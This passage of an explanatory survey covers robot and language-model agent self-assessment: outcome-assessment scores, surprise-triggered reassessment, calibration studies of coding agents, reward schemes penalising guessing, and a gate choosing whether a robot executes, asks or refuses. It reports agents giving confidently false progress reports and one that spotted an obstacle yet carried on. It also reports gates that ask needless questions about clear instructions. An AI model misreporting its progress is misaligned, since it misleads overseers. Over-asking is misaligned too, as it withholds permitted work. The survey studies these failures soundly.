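| −0.75 to −0.25 | bad |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | fair |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | good |
| 0.75 to 1 | very good |

The formula printed in that study is wrong. It omits the logarithm and the minus sign, giving 2 / (1 + e^(U/L)) − 1. The study also defines L so that L is negative when the standard is 0. As printed, the formula never gives a score below 0. If L is made positive, the score is never above 0 and falls as the robot gets better. Either way, a robot that is certain to fail scores 0, which means "fair". The later paper *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, which uses a scale from 0 to 1, restores the minus sign but still omits the logarithm, so its printed formula can't go below 0.5. Yet its robot's confidence drops to almost zero when a wall blocks the path, so the software evidently used a different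 formula.

Even when it is computed correctly, the score depends heavily on how somebody measures the worst outcomes. Robot B from the earlier comparison delivers in 29 minutes nine times out of ten and otherwise loses the package. If the customer considers a lost package as bad as one that takes 120 minutes, then for a 30-minute limit U is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and L is 0.1 × 90 = 9. The score is −0.82, or "very bad", although B has a 90 percent chance of meeting the limit. With the customer's four grades instead of minutes, the same robot scored 0.64.

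Raising the distances in U and L to the power of zero removes this dependence. U then becomes the probability p of meeting the standard, L becomes 1 − p, and the score is 2p − 1, which is the probability score on another scale. Israelsen and colleagues recommend this for tasks that either succeed or fail. For other tasks, they prefer the version with distances because it also reflects how far the results are from the standard. But that version gives a score of 0 both to a robot that is equally likely to gain or lose 1 point and to one that is equally likely to gain or lose 100. The researchers suggest computing it for a range of standards to give a more complete assessment.

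In the main example, an adversary pursues a delivery vehicle through a simulated road network. The score is lowest on a network where the vehicle can't escape, and rises as the network offers more routes to the goal. The vehicle uses the best possible plan on each network, so a low score reflects a hard task rather than poor planning. The solver-quality factor assesses the robot's planner by comparing its results with those of a trusted planner.

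All of these simulations inherit the errors of the robot's model, such as a map that still shows a closed bridge.

### Event-triggered reassessment

Conlon and his co-authors deal with outdated models by having the robot repeat its outcome assessment when something unexpected happens. Before departure, the robot simulates the task and stores the observations it predicts for each step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one.

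Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to seeing no craters, 0.2 to seeing one, 0.07 to two and 0.03 to three. The index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.1 if it sees one crater and 0.03 if it sees two. In the delivery experiments of Conlon and colleagues, the robot simulated the rest of the task again from its current position when the index fell below 0.05.

In the experiment with moving obstacles described earlier, the robot could deliver to any of three places. It chose the one for which its confidence was highest and could switch to another after a reassessment. In another experiment, the researchers added and removed obstacles during 100 runs of each of two sequences. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A supervisor could give the robot more freedom when the task becomes easier, but an alarm that only detects faults would miss that change.

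*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* examines how long this approach takes with a wheeled robot, in simulation and in a laboratory. The surprise check took 0.003 seconds, but each reassessment in the simulated experiment took about 46 seconds because it ran ten detailed simulations. The robot had 60 seconds to reach its goal, not counting the time spent on assessment. In an actual emergency, the robot might have to stop until the reassessment finished.

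A more sensitive trigger made the reported confidence more accurate but increased the computing time. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the reports with those the robot would have given if it had reassessed itself at every step, not with how often it reached the goal. This comparison measures how outdated a report is, but would not reveal an error that affects every reassessment. The robot also had a sensor that could detect the obstacles and add them to its model. Without such a sensor, a robot that detects it is moving too slowly but can't identify the cause may repeat its original forecast.

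The paper also demonstrates how a supervisor could use the verbal levels to decide when to take control, but it doesn't compare them with probabilities or a plain yes or no. None of the other experiments shows which form serves users better either. The online study compared verbal levels with random reports and with no reports. Assumption-alignment tracking would suit a direct comparison because it can produce a time, a probability and a yes or no for the same run, but its case studies involved no users.

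### Robots run by general-purpose models

Robots controlled by general-purpose AI models can reassess themselves without hand-written checkers or a simulator. To test how well such models notice changes, Yang and colleagues interfered with a simulated agent's household tasks. Objects slipped from the agent's hand, doors failed to open and lights came back on. About half of the 800 runs included at least one such disturbance, which the agent had to detect from the next image and a list of visible objects.

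The eight models usually recognised real progress, but they often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One agent was supposed to eat bread, ate an eggplant instead and reported progress with 96 percent confidence. The models also missed setbacks. One agent correctly reported progress with 99 percent confidence after picking up a mop, then reported "no change" with the same confidence after dropping it. A simple check of whether the agent was holding the mop would have caught the error.

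Late in the runs, the models overestimated how much of the task they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. These estimates got worse while the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, as the forecasts had less of the task left to predict.

Mistakes about single steps also affected the forecasts. Models usually kept their forecast from one report to the next and became more confident in it after reporting progress, even when the report was false. When a model falsely reported progress and also changed its forecast, the predicted share of completed requirements rose by an average of 31 percentage points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

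## Experiments that ask language-model agents for their chance of success

Software repair suits experiments on stated probabilities because automated tests determine whether each repair works. Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software projects in which the average repair changes 107 lines across about four files. They tested three models from late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One copy of each model wrote the repairs, and another copy estimated the repairs' probability of success.

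The estimating copy could read files but not change them or run the tests. Before the work began, it saw only the task description and the project. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the run. Afterwards it reviewed the finished repair, either with ordinary instructions or with instructions to look for bugs before giving a number. The table gives the average stated probability at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets:

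| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Ordinary review afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
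| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks, but the probability of success in its ordinary reviews averaged 77 percent. Its advance estimates averaged 99 percent, which leaves almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

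If each agent had forecast its own average success rate for every task, its Brier score would have been better (lower) than with any of the estimates it made before or after the work. For Claude, that constant forecast would score 0.20, while Claude's best actual score was 0.26, from the review that looks for bugs.

### Advance estimates and later reviews

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review of the result, although they had more information during the review. The differences are not statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, so even its advance estimates may be no better than chance.

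Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the advance estimate was 45 percent, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting without a reference to consult. After seeing a neat repair, the reviewer put the chance of success at 82 percent, but the repair failed.

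Tracking the estimates during a run didn't help much either. Claude's estimates fell during the run on 97 percent of tasks and GPT's on 71 percent, but they fell by similar amounts whether the repair succeeded or failed. Claude's fell slightly further when the repair succeeded. An operator who stopped Claude's runs whenever confidence dropped sharply would have been at least as likely to stop a successful repair as a failed one.

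Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates and reduced the expected calibration error of all three, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. In one task, the repair was a one-line change in a library catalogue, and it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 percent because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

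A lower average can reduce the ECE of an overconfident model without adding information about which repairs work. This happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so for these two models the search for bugs may have found real faults. With so few successes, neither model's difference is statistically significant. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly concludes that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence, and that calibration depends on the wording of the prompt.

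Asking another model for a second opinion does little to guard against overconfidence. If an estimate above 50 percent counts as a prediction of success, the three models' advance predictions agreed on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Favouritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively.

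### Estimates after every step

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested a wider range of models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It began with 1,140 short Python tasks and asked each model for its probability of success before each attempt, warning that failure would be a very serious mistake. Every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

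The researchers tested longer tasks with SWE-bench Verified, another software-repair benchmark. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and had to estimate their chance of success after every call. The researchers told the models that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates rather than the repairs. Even so, all of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. For four of the ten models, the AUROC was significantly higher after the repair than after the first call. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

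The Sonnet models' discrimination first improved and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but confidence on the failed tasks eventually caught up.

Confidence therefore rose during the work for the Sonnet models in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, but fell for Claude Opus 4.5 in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The experiments used different models and tasks, but which agent gave the estimate may also matter. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that read an unfinished record.

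### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also gave the models a reason to decline work. They offered each model nine contracts in a row for short Python tasks. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. It could see the results of earlier contracts. Half of the tasks were ones every model had solved in advance, and half were ones no model had solved. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

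After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50 percent. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but its acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth contract. Its profit rose although its AUROC did not. It already ranked the tasks better than chance, but at first it had accepted too many that it ranked low.

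### Whether the fault is in the estimate or the decision

An agent might make bad choices because its probabilities are wrong or because it ignores them. Its decisions about the contracts help show which. If an agent states a probability p of success, its expected profit from accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so an agent that cares only about average profit should accept when p is above 0.5. One that dislikes risk should require a higher probability. For each model and each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues found the probability threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the decisions, and every model was averse to risk.

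Suppose a model accepts a contract whenever it states a chance of success of at least 0.7, and it states 0.8 for a group of tasks of which it can solve half. Its estimate implies an average profit of 60 cents per contract, but it earns nothing on average. If it had stated 0.5, the same rule would have led it to decline. The rule is sound and the shortfall comes entirely from the estimate, so better estimates would improve the model's choices without any change to the rule.

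Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues also derive how much each model values a profit of w dollars, written u(w), from its threshold p_T at that level of profit:

p_T · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

They count it as a sign of rationality that u always rises with profit. But the equation can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p_T) / p_T] · [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

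so with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives a u that rises. The real evidence is the consistency of the thresholds. Even that is easy to achieve for a model that accepts nearly every contract, since a very low threshold then predicts almost every decision. The models also had to give the probability and the decision in the same line, which probably encouraged them to match.

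An agent that isn't asked for its chance of success may notice an obstacle and still fail to act on it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 64 computer tasks, each with a hidden or obvious obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agents identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84 percent) but responded fully correctly in only 26 (41 percent). A fully correct response meant formally abandoning the task for the right reason without inventing a result, so some of the gap may reflect failures to follow the procedure. Still, better estimates alone wouldn't fix an agent that identifies an obstacle and carries on.

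The researchers adjusted the instructions and software around GPT-5.5 solely to increase correct refusals in a simulated shop. On new tasks, the rate of correct refusals stayed at 25 percent, while the success rate on feasible tasks fell from 59 to 28 percent.

### Models tested in late 2026

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. Each model then attempted every task 32 times. GLM-5.2, the largest model, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Tmax-9B, a small model, was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, the model it is based on, by 38 and 41.

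All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but not by enough. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate dropped from 42 to 22 percent, while its average estimate dropped only from about 80 to 63 percent. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

The errors were larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 geometry conjectures that it gave at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were already settled or badly worded, 87 remained. The stated probabilities implied that the model would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with computer-checked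 proofs.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent for every conjecture would have scored. But the AUROC was 0.71, and a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the conjectures the model rated highest. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70.

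With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1. The successes also weren't independent, since one argument settled three linked conjectures and another settled two. The experiment selected only problems that the model gave at least a 50 percent chance of success, so it provides no information about how the model rates problems it doesn't expect to solve.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy for agents that answer questions. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 percent. In one test, 123 answers in that range averaged 98.5 percent confidence, and 83 percent were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. Overconfidence appears in all of the studies, but these late-2026 figures can't be combined with the 2025 results to show a trend, because the tasks range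 from everyday questions to open conjectures.

### How training rewards a guess

The way developers train and grade models may be part of the cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining.

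They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated target t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The target works like the assertion threshold θ, so this scheme rewards a sound yes or no about the model's own ability. It doesn't require the model to state a probability.

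Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the probability itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²,

which is the usual point for correctness minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which leaves p², and p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Honesty about the probability therefore never makes a worse answer more profitable.

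The point for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score brings this problem back, even with the point for correctness. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model states 50% confidence, the expected reward is then 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer's expected reward is 0.25.

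Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to answer questions that require combining several facts. Training with right-or-wrong rewards gave an accuracy of 63.0 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Adding the Brier term gave an accuracy of 62.1 percent and an ECE of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the original model's ECE was 0.40. Right-or-wrong training raised it to 0.46, and training with the Brier term lowered it to 0.21, which means the stated confidence on these unfamiliar questions was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

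### Training agents on the outcome of the whole task

An agent takes many steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026, extends the Brier reward to this case, again with Qwen2.5-7B. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step the agent chose an action and stated the probability c that the whole attempt would succeed. In training it made six attempts at each task, and each step earned 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

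Four versions of this training lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. As mentioned earlier, the agent achieved much of this by learning its average success rate. Its mean stated probability fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, and only 6 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts. (Failed attempts last longer, so they account for most of the steps.)

The length of failed attempts also distorts the AUROC. Over whole attempts, a formula that simply lowers the confidence at every step does at least as well as the trained agents. On the first three steps, which are a fairer test, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of these steps, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. The agent's success rate on the tasks stayed at about 20 percent.

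When the study compares different tasks, the agent's AUROC for the first three steps rises from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one version's gain is statistically significant. When it compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, no version improves significantly. A delivery robot with this kind of training might recognise a difficult address before leaving, but not notice that today's trip to an ordinary address is going wrong. Its estimates could help decide whether to accept a job, but wouldn't reliably show when to stop halfway.

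The training method probably explains this. If all six attempts at a task fail, every step gets the same label, so the agent can learn that the task is hard but not what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. The evidence is limited because each version was trained only once and the comparisons within tasks used between 7 and 13 tasks. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent did get better at distinguishing attempts at the same task during the first three steps, by 0.07 AUROC, but the improvement disappeared over the whole attempt.

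### An overconfident number or a cautious yes or no

These results suggest that an operator who believes a precise-looking figure such as 77 percent may be worse off than one who hears a cautious "no", which is an objection to asking for probabilities at all. The user described earlier pays 5 for supervision and loses 20 from a failure, and so leaves the agent alone when its chance of success is above 75 percent. If Gemini 3 Pro's reviewer gave its average of 77 percent for every repair, this user would never supervise. With a failure rate of 0.78, the user would lose an average of 0.78 × 20 = 15.6 per task, compared with 5 for supervising every task.

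The objection is right about a user who takes the number at face value, but a yes-or-no answer calculated from the same estimate would be "yes" at this user's threshold and lead to the same loss. To make the answer cautious, someone has to raise the threshold or lower the estimates, and needs past results to know by how much. The operator could use those results to correct the probability instead.

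Reducing GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's probabilities for the conjectures to yes or no would lose information. Suppose it had answered "yes" at 0.8 and above. It settled 3 of the 9 conjectures in that range and 6 of the other 78, so an operator could learn from this record that "yes" means about a 33 percent chance of success and "no" about 8 percent. But the operator would not see which "no" conjectures were rated in the 0.70s and which in the 0.50s, and those in the 0.70s seem to be better prospects, although the counts are small.

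Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling, the curve-fitting method described earlier, reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC remained 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35 percent. They would stop an operator from trusting the agent too much, though they would give little help in choosing which repairs to check.

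A correction also depends on the tasks used to fit it. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate whether answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.24 on the six other sets. The second figure improves on the uncorrected 0.46 but is still too high for a user whose decision depends on the difference between 75 and 95 percent. Even familiar work can be too varied for a single correction. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) finds that one Platt curve brings the ECE below 0.08 on two code-revision tasks, while the lowest ECEs on a third are generally above 0.14.

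Corrections may carry over better between similar tasks. In the command-line experiment by Suvarna and colleagues, subtracting each model's average error on the easier benchmark from its estimates on the harder one would have left an average error of only 2 or 3 points. Individual estimates could still be far off, as with the task that Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88 percent chance of solving and never solved.

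For a kind of task on which an agent has no record, a cautious default, such as supervising every attempt, is safer than acting on the agent's stated probability. Twenty attempts can expose an error as large as Gemini's. Four successes in 20 attempts give a 95 percent interval of 8 to 42 percent for the success rate, which excludes an average forecast of 77 percent.

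## Experiments that compare several forms of report from one model

To measure the effect of a report's form, an experimenter has to ask the same model about the same case in several ways. CATWAY does this for instructions given to a robot, and uses a language model's answers to decide whether the robot should execute an instruction, ask a question or refuse.

Derner sorts instructions into four conditions. A clear instruction is feasible and permitted, and has one reasonable reading. An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings, as "Put a bolt in tray 1" does in a workshop with three types of bolt. An infeasible one needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority. Only infeasibility directly concerns the robot's proficiency, and it is judged as a yes or no. No robot carried out any of the instructions,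 so the experiment can't show how likely a robot would be to drop the bolt.

The operator sets the loss for each combination of action and condition. Derner's main experiment uses these values:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, as in Yao's rule, but with four conditions instead of two. It can get the probabilities of the conditions from several kinds of report:

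- a vote, in which the model names one of the four conditions ten times, with some randomness in its answers
- a stated probability for each condition
- graded scores from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk
- yes-or-no answers about safety, feasibility and ambiguity

CATWAY combines the vote with the graded scores, using weights from a logistic regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. The vote takes ten model calls and the scores take one.

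Derner tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives the mean loss per instruction over these six configurations. The columns cover 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for two new robots, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers:

| What the model provides | Calls | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
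|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word: execute, ask or refuse | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| The same, with the losses in the prompt | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Graded scores | 1 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Stated probabilities | 1 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Ten votes | 10 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Stated probabilities and graded scores | 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
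| Ten votes and graded scores (CATWAY) | 11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The reports in the first three rows used no labelled examples, while Derner fitted the others to the 432 household instructions. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference between a one-word answer and a probability comes from the form of report rather than the fitting. Among the fitted reports, a single call for stated probabilities did about as well as ten votes did on household instructions, and better elsewhere.

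### When all ten votes agree

On the instructions used for fitting, all ten votes agreed in 74 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the configuration, so the vote count rarely showed an intermediate degree of certainty.

The gate that uses only votes estimates the probability of condition c as

p_c = (n_c + ν) / (10 + 4ν),

where n_c is the number of votes for c. The constant ν, fitted to the labelled instructions, leaves some probability for conditions that received no votes. For Gemma without reasoning, ν is 0.447. If all ten votes are for "clear", that condition gets a probability of 0.886 and each of the others gets 0.038. The expected losses are

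- execute: 0.038 × (5 + 3 + 20) = 1.06
- ask: 0.886 × 1 + 0.038 × (0 + 1 + 2) = 1.00
- refuse: 0.886 × 4 + 0.038 × 3 = 3.66.

The gate asks, by a narrow margin, and it does so for every instruction with ten votes for "clear" because the calculation is the same. For GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, ν is 0.398, which lowers the expected loss of executing to 0.96, so the gate executes all of these instructions. The decision switches at ν = 5/12, or about 0.417. Fitting ν therefore sets a single decision for the whole group and doesn't help the gate distinguish one unanimous "clear" from another.

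The fitted ν was above 5/12 for two of the six configurations, Gemma and Haiku without reasoning. Their vote-only gates never executed a clear instruction in any of the tests. Asking was defensible for Gemma on household instructions, because 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 such votes were right, and every question was unnecessary. The gate's mean loss with those robots was 0.27, compared with 0.09 when Gemma just named an action.

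Which configurations fail depends partly on chance. When Derner repeatedly resampled the labelled instructions, Gemma's ν exceeded the limit 51 percent of the time and Luna's 41 percent.

The gates' decisions also depend on the losses. If the loss for executing an unsafe instruction is 5 instead of 20, the limit rises to 1.11 and all six vote-only gates execute the instruction when the vote is unanimously "clear". If the loss is 100, the limit falls to 0.096 and all but one of them ask after the same vote.

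Graded scores can distinguish between two instructions that both received ten "clear" votes, because their risk scores can still differ. With the new robots, CATWAY executed between 89 and 100 percent of the instructions that received a unanimous "clear". For Gemma without reasoning, adding graded scores reduced the mean loss on TRUST-NAV from 0.49 to 0.09.

The vote fails when this coarse report is combined with a rule that needs fine probabilities, but it can still be useful with a different rule. Derner also tried a rule that uses the same ten votes to keep a set of plausible conditions, and executes if "clear" is the only one left. This rule matched CATWAY with the new robots and on TRUST-NAV, but its mean loss on household instructions was 0.40, compared with CATWAY's 0.28.

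### New robots and the cost of eleven calls

The new robots were an arm in a production cell and a delivery robot in a research building. Derner changed nothing that had been fitted to the household instructions and compared CATWAY with three ways of using the model directly. In two of them, the model gave the one-word answers, with and without stated losses. In the third, the model wrote a plan, and the plan's first step counted as the decision.

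With six configurations, this gave 18 comparisons on each set of instructions. CATWAY had a significantly lower loss in all 18 comparisons on household instructions, in 9 with the new robots and in 10 on TRUST-NAV, and it was never significantly worse. But outside the household set, it significantly beat the prompt with stated losses for only two of the six configurations. A single call may be enough for a model that takes stated losses into account.

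The transfer test was also fairly easy. Derner wrote the instructions for the new robots with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, and they were easier for the models than the household instructions. TRUST-NAV is the harder test because other people wrote it, but it has no unsafe instructions.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, across 852 decisions. The prompt with stated losses led to five executions, too few to establish a difference. But CATWAY's caution also meant that it executed only 72 percent of the clear household instructions, compared with 92 percent for the plain one-word answer.

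Combining stated probabilities with graded scores takes two calls instead of eleven and keeps most of the benefit. The loss is about 0.05 higher per household instruction and 0.02 higher with the new robots. An unnecessary question about a clear instruction adds 1 to the loss, so the nine extra calls save the equivalent of one such question in about 20 household instructions, or one in about 50 with the new robots. The whole experiment used about 250,000 calls for roughly $41, so eleven calls cost about a fifth of a cent. For a robot that has to wait for the answers, the delay probably matters more than the price.

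### Several reports on the same household task

CATWAY assesses an instruction before the robot acts. EmbodiedMonitor, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues that supplied the household agents discussed earlier, collects several reports throughout a task. Its library of 41,321 simulated tasks ranges from waving to jobs with several goals in a set order. In the experiment, eight models each attempted the same 100 tasks from this library.

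After each action, the model lists the requirements it has met so far and those it expects to have met by the end. It also classifies the last step as progress, no change or regression. With each report, it gives the probability that the report is exactly right.

The reports cover different things. Suppose an agent must put a key on a table. Picking up the key is progress, and dropping it on the way is a regression. But the only requirement is that the key is on the table, so the correct list of met requirements is empty both before and after the drop. A quality level based on the share of requirements met would stay at zero, and only the report on the most recent step could show the drop.

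The table gives the range across the eight models for each kind of report. The AUROC measures how well the stated probabilities separate correct reports from incorrect ones, rather than successful tasks from failed ones.

| Report | ECE | ECE after correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | 0.14–0.55 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.72–0.87 |
| Requirements met so far | 0.05–0.23 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.63–0.93 |
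| Change in the last step | 0.06–0.30 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.53–0.83 |
| Forecast during the task | 0.09–0.45 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Review after the task | 0.09–0.35 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.69–0.86 |

Before a task, the models generally forecast near-complete success, and their stated probabilities were furthest off for these forecasts. Yang and colleagues fitted the correction separately for each model and kind of report, and it helped in every case. The most striking improvement was in Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports on the last step, where the ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.0003. The correction achieved this by moving all the probabilities into one narrow range that matched the average accuracy. The corrected probabilities had an AUROC of 0.53, so they give an operator almost no help in choosing which steps to check.

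The models often reported false progress and missed setbacks. In one run, the model made both errors when a piece of bread fell from the agent's hand. The model reported progress with 88 percent confidence, reasoning that an empty hand meant the agent had eaten the bread. But the bread was visible on the floor, and the agent's hunger level hadn't changed.

The causes of false progress reports differed between models. About 71 percent of GPT-6 Luna's false reports came from acting on the wrong object. For GPT-6.1 Terra, 54 percent came from acting on relevant objects without meeting the task's conditions, such as sitting down before closing the door. Better object recognition would probably help Luna, and explicit checks of the task's conditions would probably help Terra. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, classified the errors.

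### What a final yes or no would have hidden

If the models had reported only whether they expected to meet every requirement, their answer would have been "yes" both before and after about 80 percent of the steps. The forecast stayed the same from one report to the next 87.5 percent of the time, and 91 percent of these unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. Even when the forecast stayed the same, the models generally stated lower probabilities after reporting a regression, which a plain "yes" would not have shown.

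A yes or no at the end would hide even more. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can complete a task after confidently missing a regression along the way. An evaluator who scored only its final, correct "yes" would find no fault. If the task fails, a final "no" is correct whether the model noticed the dropped bread immediately or believed for several steps that the agent had eaten it. The delay matters because a supervisor who knew at the time might have been able to pick up the bread.

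### Numbers, words and yes-or-no answers to the same questions

Other experiments compare ways for a model to report its confidence on exam questions with known answers. These questions provide little direct evidence about long tasks, but they allow many comparisons under the same conditions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly available models each option of a multiple-choice question. They asked each model whether the option was true, how confident it was as a percentage, and where its confidence fell on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The true-or-false question produced a probability score because they recorded the probability that the model gave to "true" as its next word.

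In ordinary chat use, the average ECE was 0.29 for the true-or-false probability, 0.50 for the seven-step scale and 0.61 for the percentage. The errors are large partly because three out of four options were wrong, and the models often rated wrong options highly. The advantage of words over percentages is also hard to judge, because it depends on the values assigned to the words. The researchers counted "high" as 0.83 and "very high" as 1, and lower values would have given an overconfident model a better score.

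The same study tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own instead of the user's, by 16 points for the true-or-false probability, 18 for the percentage and 27 for the seven-step verbal scale.

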